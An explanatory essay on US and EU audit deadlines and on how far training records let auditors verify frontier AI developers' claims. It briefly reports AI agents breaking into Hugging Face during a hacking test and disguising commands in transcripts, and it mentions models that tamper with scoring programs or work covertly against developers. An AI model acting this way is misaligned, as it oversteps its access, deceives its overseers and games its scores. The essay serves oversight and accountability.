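# Audit deadlines and the verifiability of frontier AI training records

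## What an audit of training records is

In an audit of training records, someone independent of an AI company compares what the company says about how it built and tested a model with the documents and machine logs from that work. Until recently, companies chose when and how to let outsiders see such material. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Other laws, bills and agreements now also set dates for parts of the process. If an auditor must sign its report by a fixed day and part of a training run's log is missing, it is unclear what the auditor can truthfully say.

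In a hypothetical case, the log of a forty-day run has no entries for six days. The auditor can describe what the other thirty-four days show, name the missing days and report the developer's explanation for the gap. Any further conclusion depends on the claim being tested. If the developer claims that the run used more than a certain amount of computing power, the surviving entries may already prove it. If the developer claims that the monitoring worked throughout, or that the model never tried to get around it, the auditor can't confirm the claim, even if the rest of the log shows no problems. Signing "no problems found" despite such a gap would be literally true but badly misleading. An auditor who has too little evidence for any conclusion can formally say so by issuing a disclaimer of opinion.

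Engineers can regenerate the build log of ordinary software by repeating the build, but a developer cannot replace missing training records by training the model again, because training does not run identically twice. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) therefore treats the original record as the only authoritative account of how a given version of a model was made.

### Training records and incident logs

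Training means adjusting a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In pre-training, the developer feeds a very large amount of text and other data through the model, and software alters the weights a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. A training run leaves lists of data sources, versions of the code, a log of the computing power used, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way.

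Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and a scoring system grades the attempts. The software then adjusts the weights to favour whatever earned high scores. The characteristic record of this stage is the transcript, which is the text of a single attempt, including the model's reasoning, the commands it issued and the output they returned. In evaluation, staff test a saved version of the model on set tasks and note the results, without changing the weights. Managers use those results when they decide whether to release the model.

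A training record is any document or machine log that shows how a developer trained a model, including any training after the first large run. The US state laws apply to frontier developers, which are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* counts later reinforcement learning towards that total. Training records also cover human decisions, and *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends logging approvals to start a large run, exceptions for particular data sources, and release decisions alongside the technical material.

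An incident log is the developer's record of events in which a model or its safeguards failed, with the times, the evidence and the response. Software writes most training logs automatically, so a missing stretch tends to show as a jump in the times or step numbers. An incident log, by contrast, gains an entry only when somebody notices an event and decides that it belongs there. A missing event therefore leaves no visible gap, and an auditor has to look for it in other records.

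### Audits, evaluations, investigations and company reports

Four activities draw on these records, and it is easy to take one for another.

In an audit, an independent party checks stated claims against evidence and signs a conclusion. The audits in the new laws are compliance audits, which test whether the developer followed the statute and its own published safety framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that staff will not use a new model widely inside the company until a risk committee has reviewed the model's test results. The auditor asks for the committee's minutes, compares their dates with the records of internal use, and signs a conclusion on whether the developer kept the promise. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) adds a harder test, in which a company's in-house auditors look for documented occasions when the framework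 stopped or materially changed a decision. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, California law similarly defines a covered AI audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply, although the state does not require any developer to buy one.

In a compliance audit, training records are evidence about the developer's conduct. A developer could pass with a dangerous model if its framework allowed what the developer did.

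An evaluation measures the model or the safeguards around it. In November 2026 OpenAI named four outside assessors that would work with its internal systems. One of them, Apollo Research, receives selected models, some of them unreleased, along with training data and records of flagged behaviour, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It is to judge whether the models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Whether OpenAI obeyed a particular statute is a separate question. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves "verification" for confirming one specific claim, such as a figure for training compute. It uses "audit" more broadly than the statutes do, for a combination of verifying claims and evaluating systems and practices against standards.

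An investigation is an attempt to find out what happened in a particular event and why. In July 2026, agents (models acting on their own through software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was putting them through a hacking test. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the range of dates that the investigation covered.

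The investigators' main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. This evidence was incomplete, because a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing. It was also inaccurate in places, because agents had disguised one command as another in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. The disguises that the investigators saw were all small in scale, but counting files would not have exposed them.

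OpenAI published its own report on the Hugging Face incident, drawing in part on METR's findings. METR did not see the report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of METR's investigation. METR's report is therefore not a check on OpenAI's, though a reader could easily take it for one. Company reports still matter, because insiders usually know the most about their systems. But Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders have good reason to distrust companies that grade "their own homework", given how self-assessment has worked in other industries.

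### Engagement, delivery and publication deadlines

An engagement deadline is the date by which a developer must hire its auditor. A delivery deadline is the date by which the auditor must hand over its report. A publication deadline is the date by which the report, or a summary of it, must be public.

A rule can set a date for one step of an audit and leave the others open. The six technology companies that signed an accord with the White House in 2026 agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December of that year, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Reuters also lists a board committee meeting by the end of January 2027 but gives no date for the auditor's findings. The Illinois Act sets a date for hiring the auditor and allows thirty days for publication after the developer receives the report, but it doesn't say when the developer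 must receive it. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, follows the same pattern for its compliance audit.

This may not be an oversight. An official can easily confirm that a contract exists or that a report is on a website, but no outsider can easily tell how many weeks of testing a training run needs. Even practitioners are unsure. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that fully investigating an AI agent's misbehaviour could take weeks or months. Qualified auditors are also scarce. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start of the Illinois audits leaves roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. A hiring deadline gives would-be auditors a reason to prepare before anyone has settled how long an audit should last.

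But if the clock for publication starts only when the developer receives the report, and nothing sets a date for delivering the report, then publication has no fixed deadline. A developer that hires an auditor in January and receives the report in November can publish in December and still meet every date in the statute. The auditor with the broken log has the opposite problem, because a law or its contract sets a deadline for its report, and the missing days of the log will not be recovered by then.

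### Two claims about fixed dates

Supporters of audit deadlines predict that fixed dates force developers to release information they would otherwise delay. Sceptics predict that fixed dates produce documents whose contents nobody has verified. Evidence could in principle distinguish these predictions, but both can be true of the same report if it discloses new facts early and nobody has checked them.

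The disclosure claim starts from the discretion developers now have. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of results when outsiders work with confidential material. They also describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to sign off early so that a release can go ahead. A legal deadline removes part of that control. It also gives governments evidence to work with. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's frontier AI law as a way of generating evidence about risks while the technology is still changing. Companies disclose their practices, and public bodies gain the power to check those disclosures. On this view, it is better to have an imperfect report in time for a decision than a thorough one after it.

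The Hugging Face case complicates the argument because it shows that prompt outside scrutiny is possible without a statutory audit date. OpenAI had invited the investigators, and METR's findings came out on 26 August 2026, about six weeks after the attack. But the investigation depended on OpenAI's consent, and the company could redact non-public information from the findings. The disclosure claim matters most for a developer that would rather not invite investigators.

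The paperwork claim rests on what auditors can do in the time they have. METR had planned a two-day on-site visit ending on 31 July. The team went back on 5 August, partly to ask how OpenAI had put the data together, and again on 15 August, when OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts because METR had noted that the earlier data were incomplete. The team didn't learn until this third visit that "PHASEONE", which it had read as a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the activity. If a law had required signed findings on 31 July, METR could have met the deadline, but with less evidence and that mistake uncorrected. This is one investigation of an unusually complex event, so it shows how a short deadline can weaken an audit but provides little evidence of how often that would happen.

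Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could turn into a checkbox exercise, and that a conclusion that was accurate when reached may mislead within days or weeks because the systems keep changing. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, writes that the systems are evolving faster than the techniques for evaluating them. Audits also differ in how much assurance they provide, and Brundage and colleagues propose four levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies, and only at the highest can the auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

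Advocates of mandatory audits answer that auditors have a reputation to lose. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors with the big accounting firms and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. The collapse supports the advocates' argument, but it came after investors had already relied on the firm's approval.

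No developer has yet had to undergo an audit under the Illinois Act. For now the evidence has to come from the incident investigations of 2026, which no audit law ordered, and from older audit mandates in other fields, where the deadlines are comparable and the records are not. Punctuality will not settle the question, because both claims predict that reports appear on time. Other observations would favour the disclosure claim:

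- Reports contain facts, especially unwelcome ones, that the developer had not released before.
- Developers with a deadline publish sooner than similar developers without one, or sooner than they themselves did before the law.
- When lawmakers move a date, publication moves with it.
- Developers repair faults that a report identified, and a later audit confirms the repair.

A different set would favour the paperwork claim:

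- Auditors base their conclusions mainly on what the developer told them and test few records for themselves.
- Gaps come to light that existed when the auditor signed and that the report did not mention.
- Nearly every developer receives a clean conclusion, and later incidents contradict some of them.
- Developers hire on time, but the testing crowds into the last days before the report is due.
- Redactions remove from the public version the evidence, or the limits on it, that a reader would need to judge the conclusion.

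Suppose the auditor delivers a report on time that identifies the six missing days but draws no conclusion about them. The report would support the disclosure claim if the developer had not already admitted the gap. It would also weaken the paperwork claim, because readers would know which part of the run nobody had checked.

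## The records a training run leaves, and which ones the law requires

When six days are missing from a training log, an auditor looks for other records of those days. These exist only if the developer's staff or software made them and have not yet deleted them. Frontier developers rarely publish how long they keep internal logs, so outsiders have to estimate this from arithmetic and the default settings of common software.

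A forty-day training run that just reaches the legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations would need about 72,000 chips, if each chip completes 400 trillion useful operations a second. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), so a model with 500 billion weights would reach the threshold after about 33 trillion tokens.

### From the data to the saved model

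Engineers choose the data sources and write programs called filters to remove duplicates, private details or dangerous material. Other software lists the files that went into training. At four bytes a token, the text for the example run takes up roughly 130 terabytes, and the unfiltered material can be many times larger. Developers have the least reason to keep what they rejected, but an auditor needs a sample of it to check how well a filter worked. The final data set is the best evidence of whether the model was trained on a particular text. If the model was trained on the questions in a safety test, its score on that test means little. Downloading the sources again is a poor substitute for saving the data set, because web pages change.

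Engineers also write the training code and a configuration file, which holds the settings for one run. Both are small, and developers tend to keep them for years because they reuse them. The code and settings show what the developer told the machines to do. But an engineer can change a setting by hand during a run, so the auditor needs the copy the software saved when the run started and a record of any later changes.

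A scheduler, the program that assigns work to machines, records who started each job, when it ran and how many chips it used. These job records are also small. Monitoring software separately measures how hard each chip is working, often every few seconds, so its records grow quickly. Prometheus, a widely used monitoring program, deletes these measurements after fifteen days unless its operator changes the setting. With the default setting, the first day's measurements would be gone before the example run was half over. Kubernetes, a common program for managing large groups of machines, deletes its record of events after one hour by default. An auditor has to check whether the developer changed both settings, as a careful developer will have done.

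Whether a law applies at all can depend on the measurements. Suppose a developer claims that a run with half as many chips used 5 × 10²⁵ operations and so stayed below the threshold. If each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, the job records are consistent with any total up to 1.25 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold. The auditor needs the measurements to confirm that the chips ran at only 40 per cent of their top speed. Multiplying the model's size by the number of tokens gives a second estimate, but both figures come from the developer's own files.

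Checkpoints, the saved copies of the weights, are by far the largest records. The weights of the example model take up about one terabyte. A checkpoint from which training can resume also holds several running figures for every weight, and takes up about seven terabytes. Saving one every hour for forty days would fill 6.7 petabytes, about fifty times the space of the training text. Developers therefore have a reason to keep only the latest few and an occasional older one. An auditor can run and test a checkpoint, which makes it the only direct evidence of what the model could do on a given day. If the developer claims that a dangerous ability appeared only after the last safety test, an auditor with the right checkpoint can try to reproduce that test.

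### From reinforcement learning to release

In reinforcement learning, engineers build environments that each combine a task, the software tools the model may use, and a program that scores the result. The training software writes a transcript of every attempt. Ten million attempts averaging 20,000 tokens would produce about 800 gigabytes of text, far less than one full checkpoint. A developer may still delete the transcripts early, because they aren't needed for training once the software has adjusted the weights.

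A transcript shows how the model earned its score. A model that repaired a faulty program and one that tampered with the scoring program can receive the same score, and the auditor can tell them apart only by reading what each did. The auditor also needs the environment, because without the scoring program, the auditor can see the model's actions but not which of them the developer rewarded.

Test software and staff produce the evaluation results. The final scores take up little storage and usually outlast everything else, since developers publish many of them. Individual answers, abandoned tests and repeat attempts are easier to lose. An auditor who has all of these records can find out whether the developer reported a typical result or the best of several, and whether it tested the same version that it released.

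Managers record release decisions in minutes, approval forms, emails and chat messages. These records take up almost no space, but many companies automatically delete chat messages after a few months. An auditor needs these records to establish what managers knew when they approved a release. An auditor who finds a worrying transcript from May, for example, also needs evidence that a manager had heard of it before approving a release in June.

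Staff also write the incident log. Its entries are short and often kept for years, but the evidence behind them may be deleted sooner. If staff open an entry on day twenty about something that happened on day one, the chip measurements from day one may already be gone. Developers can save the evidence that remains by copying the related records as soon as they open an entry. The log is also the main evidence of when the company recognised an event as a failure, and legal reporting deadlines depend on when the developer knew.

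### Records made at the time and accounts written later

A contemporaneous record is one that a person or program made during an event or soon afterwards. A reconstructed account is one that somebody put together later from memory or surviving records. Suppose a risk committee had to review a model in March, before wide internal use. Minutes taken at the time would be a contemporaneous record, while a memo written in September to explain that the committee "would have considered" the test results in March would be a reconstruction, even if its author were sincere.

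Auditors trust the minutes more because whoever wrote them did not yet know what would go wrong or what anyone would later want to prove. By September the writer knows both, and people tend to remember events in a way that fits the outcome. Records made at the time also come from many sources. To fake a training run, someone would have to produce job records, chip measurements, checkpoints and electricity bills that all agree.

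Accounting Today's *The AI Pecora Moment* offers a precedent from finance. In 1933 Ferdinand Pecora, counsel to the US Senate Banking Committee, investigated the financial collapse by subpoenaing the country's leading bankers and having them explain themselves under oath from their own records. Because those records already existed, the bankers had little room to improve on them. Pecora could do this without a new disclosure law, but he relied on the banks having kept their books.

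A record made at the time can still be false. In the Hugging Face case, some of the agents disguised their commands, so the transcripts made at the time were partly misleading. The selection of records can also be flawed. Each transcript that METR received dated from the event, but OpenAI assembled the collection later, and the first version was incomplete. An auditor therefore has to ask who chose the records as well as who wrote them.

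An engineer's later explanation can still help an auditor interpret a log, because logs are full of internal names and abbreviations that outsiders misread. Relying on that explanation in place of a log that no longer exists is much riskier.

### What the law requires developers to keep

The retention duties in current laws and bills are narrow compared with this list. Most cover documents that developers or auditors write about the training, rather than records that the training itself produces.

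| Rule | What somebody must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation of the model | The EU representative of a developer based elsewhere keeps a copy for 10 years after the model enters the EU market |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Earlier versions of that documentation; for the most capable models, also descriptions of evaluations and safeguards | 10 years after the model enters the EU market |
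| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Information about serious incidents | At least 5 years |
| California's SB 53 | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years |
| Illinois Act | The unredacted audit report | While a frontier model is deployed, plus 5 years |
| Illinois Act | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The unredacted audit report | While a frontier model is deployed, plus 5 years |
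| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Information redacted from published documents | At least 5 years from publication |

The European rules require the most detail about how a developer made the model. Under the AI Act, the technical documentation for a general-purpose model covers the training method, the main design choices, the origin and filtering of the data, the computing power and the training time. The developer must keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, on request. But the documentation only describes the training. It must state how much computing power the run used, though the rules do not name the chip measurements behind that figure among the records to keep. The ten-year retention period also runs from the model's arrival on the market, so it never starts for a model that the developer uses only internally.

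The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, also covers evaluation results and incidents. Signatories must keep track of their key decisions about serious risks, but they can wait to compile this material until the AI Office requests it. The delay matters little if they still have dated minutes and messages to work from, but without those the AI Office will receive an account reconstructed after the fact.

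PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* says that developers may redact what they publish if they explain the redaction and keep the unredacted records for five years. This duty does not cover logs that developers never meant to publish, so it is much narrower than the "robust and transparent evidence environment" that the California legislature speaks of building in its findings, as recorded in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

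New York originally went further. The first version of its RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, required large developers to record their safety tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and to keep those records while the model was deployed and for five years afterwards. The amendment in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed and replaced the entire article containing that duty. The new article, which the Senate lists as taking effect on 1 January 2027, has ten sections, none headed records or retention. Any remaining duty to keep test results would have to come from the wording of the sections on transparency or reporting, or from rules the state makes later. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, lawmakers also dropped the outside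 audit that earlier drafts contained.

### The gap in the Illinois Act

Illinois kept the audit but did not require developers to retain the evidence for it. In the text the General Assembly passed, the sections that regulate developers, including the rules on incident reports, whistleblowers and penalties, contain only the two retention duties in the table. Neither duty covers training data, job records, checkpoints, transcripts or an incident log.

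The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. A lawyer could argue that a developer defeats this right by deleting logs shortly before the auditor arrives, but the Act doesn't settle the point. It also doesn't define which materials must exist. If monitoring software deleted its measurements months earlier on an ordinary schedule, the developer can give the auditor everything it has and still leave the main question unanswered.

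The auditor may not be able to preserve the evidence either. To protect trade secrets and security, the developer may restrict the auditor's note-taking and copying and forbid the auditor to keep or remove materials. The Act exempts an auditor's working papers from public disclosure if they reach the state authorities, but it doesn't say how long they must be kept. Auditors of US public companies must keep theirs for seven years. If a serious incident in 2031 cast doubt on an audit from 2028, the developer would still have the unredacted report, provided it had a frontier model in deployment throughout. But the transcripts and logs that the auditor relied on could have been deleted without anyone breaching a retention duty.

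The Act sets civil penalties for failing to publish a required document, have an audit or report an incident, but not for failing to keep a record, so even the two existing duties have weak legal backing. Developers can close part of the gap themselves, because the Act also penalizes them for breaking their own safety frameworks. A developer that promises in its framework to keep transcripts for two years is legally bound to do so, which also gives it a reason to leave the promise out.

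The state receives some dated evidence. Large developers must send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and incident reports must include a short description of the event. A developer cannot quietly rewrite a summary that an agency already holds, so an auditor who gets a copy can compare it with later accounts. However, the summaries do not include the underlying data.

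The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would set almost the same retention duties for its compliance audit but strengthen them in two ways. Developers would have to send the government an unredacted copy of whatever they redact, so that a copy exists outside the company. They could also face civil penalties for failing to retain the required records. The bill's access clause covers records, staff and systems, but again only those that exist. The bill would let a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and that power might later be used to require developers to keep logs. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was still in committee. The office of one of its backers told Saxena that the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois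 under federal control.

### Germer's argument, and the case against keeping everything

In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (2026), the accountant Jim Germer calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step forward but argues that "without contemporaneous records and truly independent verification, oversight begins too late". The timing of the laws supports his argument. They set a date for hiring an auditor, but by then the developer's software may have deleted months of evidence. More time or wider access would not let the auditor recover it.

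Cost is the weakest objection to keeping every record, at least for a single large run. At an illustrative price of $20 per terabyte a month, storing all 6.7 petabytes of hourly checkpoints would cost about $1.6 million a year. Renting 72,000 chips for forty days at $2 an hour each would cost about $138 million. Storage costs would grow if developers also had to keep records of the many experiments that never lead to a product, and a law that defines a training record broadly could cover all of them.

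Privacy is a more serious concern. Training data contain personal details, and transcripts may include conversations with users. EU data protection law forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. In May 2025 a US judge in the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and OpenAI objected that the order undermined its privacy commitments to users. The order concerned evidence for a lawsuit, but a broad duty to keep training transcripts could raise the same objection.

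Keeping records also creates a security risk, because they can be stolen. Every checkpoint is a working copy of the model, and an early one may lack the safeguards that the developer added later. Transcripts from tests on biological weapons or hacking may contain the instructions that the safeguards are supposed to block.

These objections apply more strongly to some records than to others. Job records, configuration files, scoring programs and the minutes of release decisions are small, contain little personal information beyond staff names, and are of little use to a thief compared with the weights. Requiring developers to keep them for several years would cost little and preserve much of what a compliance auditor needs. Developers could keep chip measurements and most transcripts for a shorter period, for instance until the auditor has signed the report covering those months. They could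 also keep a few checkpoints from fixed points in the run, under the same protection as the released model.

Accounting Today's *The profession that could fix AI governance hasn't been asked* points out that a bank's auditors test whether the controls over its millions of daily transactions work, instead of examining every transaction. But testing a control usually means sampling the cases it handled. If the developer has already deleted the records of some cases, the auditor can sample only from the rest, and the deleted records may be of the cases in which the control failed.

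## When audits are due under current laws and bills

A developer's software may delete a training log within weeks, so what an auditor can examine depends partly on when the developer hires the auditor. Illinois is the only US state whose law sets a deadline for hiring one. A bill in Congress would require a similar annual audit and, for the largest companies, a separate review at least every six months. The European Union, California and New York require developers to produce documents at set times but don't require them to hire an outside auditor.

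### The Illinois audit year

Section 10(d) of the Act, which the Illinois General Assembly passed as SB 315, requires a large frontier developer to "annually retain" a third party to audit it. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A developer that first passes that figure during 2028 would become large on 1 January 2029, and its duty would begin on 1 April 2029.

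The wording leaves some doubt about when the first contract is due. On a strict reading, the developer must have an auditor under contract on 1 January 2028. On a looser reading, it must hire one at some point during 2028, so a contract signed on 31 December would be in time. The looser reading would also let a developer hire its first auditor on 1 January 2028 and its next on 31 December 2029, almost two years later. The word "annually" fits this reading, because a yearly duty can be met on any day of the year. So does the fact that large developers don't need a published safety framework under the Act until 1 January 2028, which means an auditor hired on that date would have almost no compliance to check. The 90-day allowance favours the strict reading, since a grace period makes more sense if the contract is due when it ends. No court has ruled on the question, because the duty has not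 yet begun.

The Act sets no deadline for finishing the auditor's report, only a 30-day deadline for publishing it once the developer receives it. A state lawyer could argue that because the developer must buy an audit every year, each audit has to end within a year. The lawyer could also argue that hiring an auditor who never reports falls under the penalty section, which covers a developer that "fails to have a third party perform" the audit. Either argument would probably succeed against a developer whose audit never ended, but neither establishes the day a slow audit becomes late.

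The Act also doesn't specify which months an audit must cover. An auditor hired in December 2028 could review the whole year or focus on how the company works at the time of the visit. If a model finished training in December 2027, before the framework duty began, the developer had no duty under the Act to follow a framework while training it. The auditor could still check later decisions about that model, such as its release.

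### What the Illinois auditor has to check

The audit tests compliance only with section 10 ("the requirements of this Section"). Section 10 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

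The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The report must also describe the auditor's methods and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed. The lead auditor signs to certify the results. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the outcome.

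Training records matter to this audit when the framework contains a promise that only they can confirm. If a framework commits the developer to test for dangerous abilities each time a run has used another 10²⁵ operations, the auditor would need the job records to work out when each test was due and the test results to see whether it was run. If the framework says only that the developer tests "at appropriate intervals", the auditor could learn much less about compliance from the same records. The Act lists ten topics that a framework must address but leaves most of the detail to the developer, which therefore has a large say in how demanding its own audit will be.

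Section 15 normally gives a developer 72 hours to tell the state about a critical safety incident once it has good reason to believe that one has occurred. This duty is outside the audit, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer met it. The auditor may still examine how the developer handles incidents, because the framework must describe how it identifies and responds to them. The auditor has to test a promise in the framework to log every suspected incident within a day and send the serious ones to the state, but only has to confirm that a response team exists if that is all the framework mentions.

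The ban on misleading statements could also bring training records into an audit. A developer might write in a transparency report that its monitoring worked throughout training, while its incident log records a failure in the third week. The auditor would need that log to test the statement, which section 10 covers. But this works only if the developer has made such a statement, and a cautious company can avoid making one.

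Another part of the Act suggests that its drafters expected the audit to cover more. Section 17 lets developers comply with a federal law instead of the Illinois one if the state designates that law as a substitute. To qualify, the federal law must require independent audits of both risk assessments and "critical safety incident reporting", on terms at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. That condition would be odd if the Illinois audit left out incident reports. But section 10(d), which creates the audit, is limited by its wording to "this Section". A developer and its auditor can settle the doubt by including incident reports in their contract, but the Act doesn't require this. The rules on registering with the state and protecting whistleblowers are also outside section 10, so an auditor could complete the required work without reviewing any employee complaints.

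### Two kinds of review in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a U.S. House bill, would require an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. It would apply to frontier developers that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. Each would have to hire an auditor within one year of the bill becoming law, or within 90 days of qualifying if that came later, and again every year. The bill's phrase "not later than" is clearer than the Illinois wording because it makes the date an outer limit. After that, the bill has the same gap as the Illinois Act.

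This audit is narrower than the Illinois one. It tests only whether the developer followed its own framework, so it excludes transparency reports and incident reports unless the framework includes them. The framework is due on the same day as the first auditor's contract, so an auditor hired early would again have little to examine.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO). IVOs are outside assessors licensed by the Under Secretary for AI Security, a new Commerce Department official. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, which the bill defines as providing enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore pass the compliance audit by fully following a weak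 framework and still receive a poor assessment from its IVO.

The IVO would decide how often to report, but at least once every six months. Each report would start a series of steps:

- On the day it submits the report, the IVO sends it to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
- Within 14 days of receiving it, the developer tells the IVO in writing how it will act on the recommendations.
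- Within 7 days of getting that answer, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether the planned actions are adequate.
- Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a post-assessment report, including the IVO's opinion, and publishes the original with redactions.

If everyone uses all the time allowed, the IVO's opinion arrives on day 21, and the developer has nine days left to finish its submission. The government would already have had the full findings for a month. Under the compliance audit, the developer receives the report first and officials get a redacted copy up to 30 days later, a delay the developer could not impose on an IVO's findings.

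An IVO could also meet the six-month interval more easily than an auditor who arrives once a year, because the bill has it carry out "ongoing assessment" and gives it access to records, staff and systems on request. An IVO already at work during a training run could inspect chip measurements before the monitoring software deleted them, and could ask an engineer about an odd entry the same week. The IVO and the developer would both have to keep the supporting materials for at least five years. Unlike the compliance audit, each IVO report would have to state the period it covers and any material limit on the IVO's access or information.

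Between reports, the IVO would have to send a supplemental report within seven days of determining that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, that a recommended repair would no longer work, or that something the developer told the government is no longer accurate. The developer would then have seven days to respond, and the IVO another seven to give its opinion. The Under Secretary would receive both within 21 days of the developer getting the supplemental report, and therefore within 28 days of the IVO's determination.

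Those seven days run from the IVO's conclusion rather than from the event, so an IVO that spends two months investigating a suspicious transcript is on time if it reports within a week of reaching a conclusion. Waiting is risky for the IVO, because the Under Secretary could revoke its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem in a report and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to carry out. This gives an IVO a reason to put any doubts in writing early. The public might not hear of them, because the bill's publication rule covers regular assessment reports and doesn't mention supplemental ones.

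The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to reproduce an IVO's findings, to check that a developer had made a promised repair, or to follow up a serious incident. The bill sets no delivery date for these assessments, so the order or later regulations would have to set one.

### Whether federal dates would replace the Illinois ones

The U.S. House of Representatives received the bill on 23 July 2026 and sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill's sponsors were rewriting the part on state laws at the end of November and had not released a full new text. The bill has not become law and must start again if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

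As introduced, section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing rules that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. The sponsors plainly intended this to include obligations enacted before the federal law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the clause's targets. A lawyer for Illinois might still argue that such earlier obligations are not "new".

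The clause could also leave a period with no audit duty, because it would take effect on enactment, while developers would have a year from then to hire their first federal auditor. If the bill became law in its original form on 1 February 2028, Illinois would have to stop enforcing an audit duty that had begun a month earlier, and the federal one would not fall due until 1 February 2029. Enactment in early 2027 would avoid most of the gap, because the federal deadline would then arrive soon after the Illinois one.

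On 19 November Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, proposed to turn the clause into a federal "floor", so that the bill would override weaker state laws but not ones that protect the public more. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which laws are more protective. That could be hard to decide for Illinois. Its audit covers more of a developer's legal duties than the federal compliance audit would, but it has nothing like the IVO. Illinois might count as stronger if officials compared only the two annual audits, but might not if they compared the whole of each law. A developer could also face two overlapping annual audits, because the Illinois Act would let it use a federal substitute only if that substitute requires an audit of incident reporting, which the federal compliance audit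 doesn't clearly include.

Industry and state lawmakers disagree about whether that overlap is worth avoiding. At a conference covered in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued for one national standard because conflicting state rules are costly, especially for small companies. That argument is weaker for frontier audits, since the Illinois duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, objected that a three-year ban on state rules would be "a lifetime in AI". According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the three-year limit comes from a draft that the sponsors circulated in June. The ban in H.R. 9925 has no end date, so his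 objection is stronger against that bill.

The next Congress may start from a different text. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, and Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting an auditing bill with its own federal floor. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain, because a Republican president would have to sign it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think states may still move faster than Congress. Developers preparing for 2028 can plan only around the Illinois date, which could also change.

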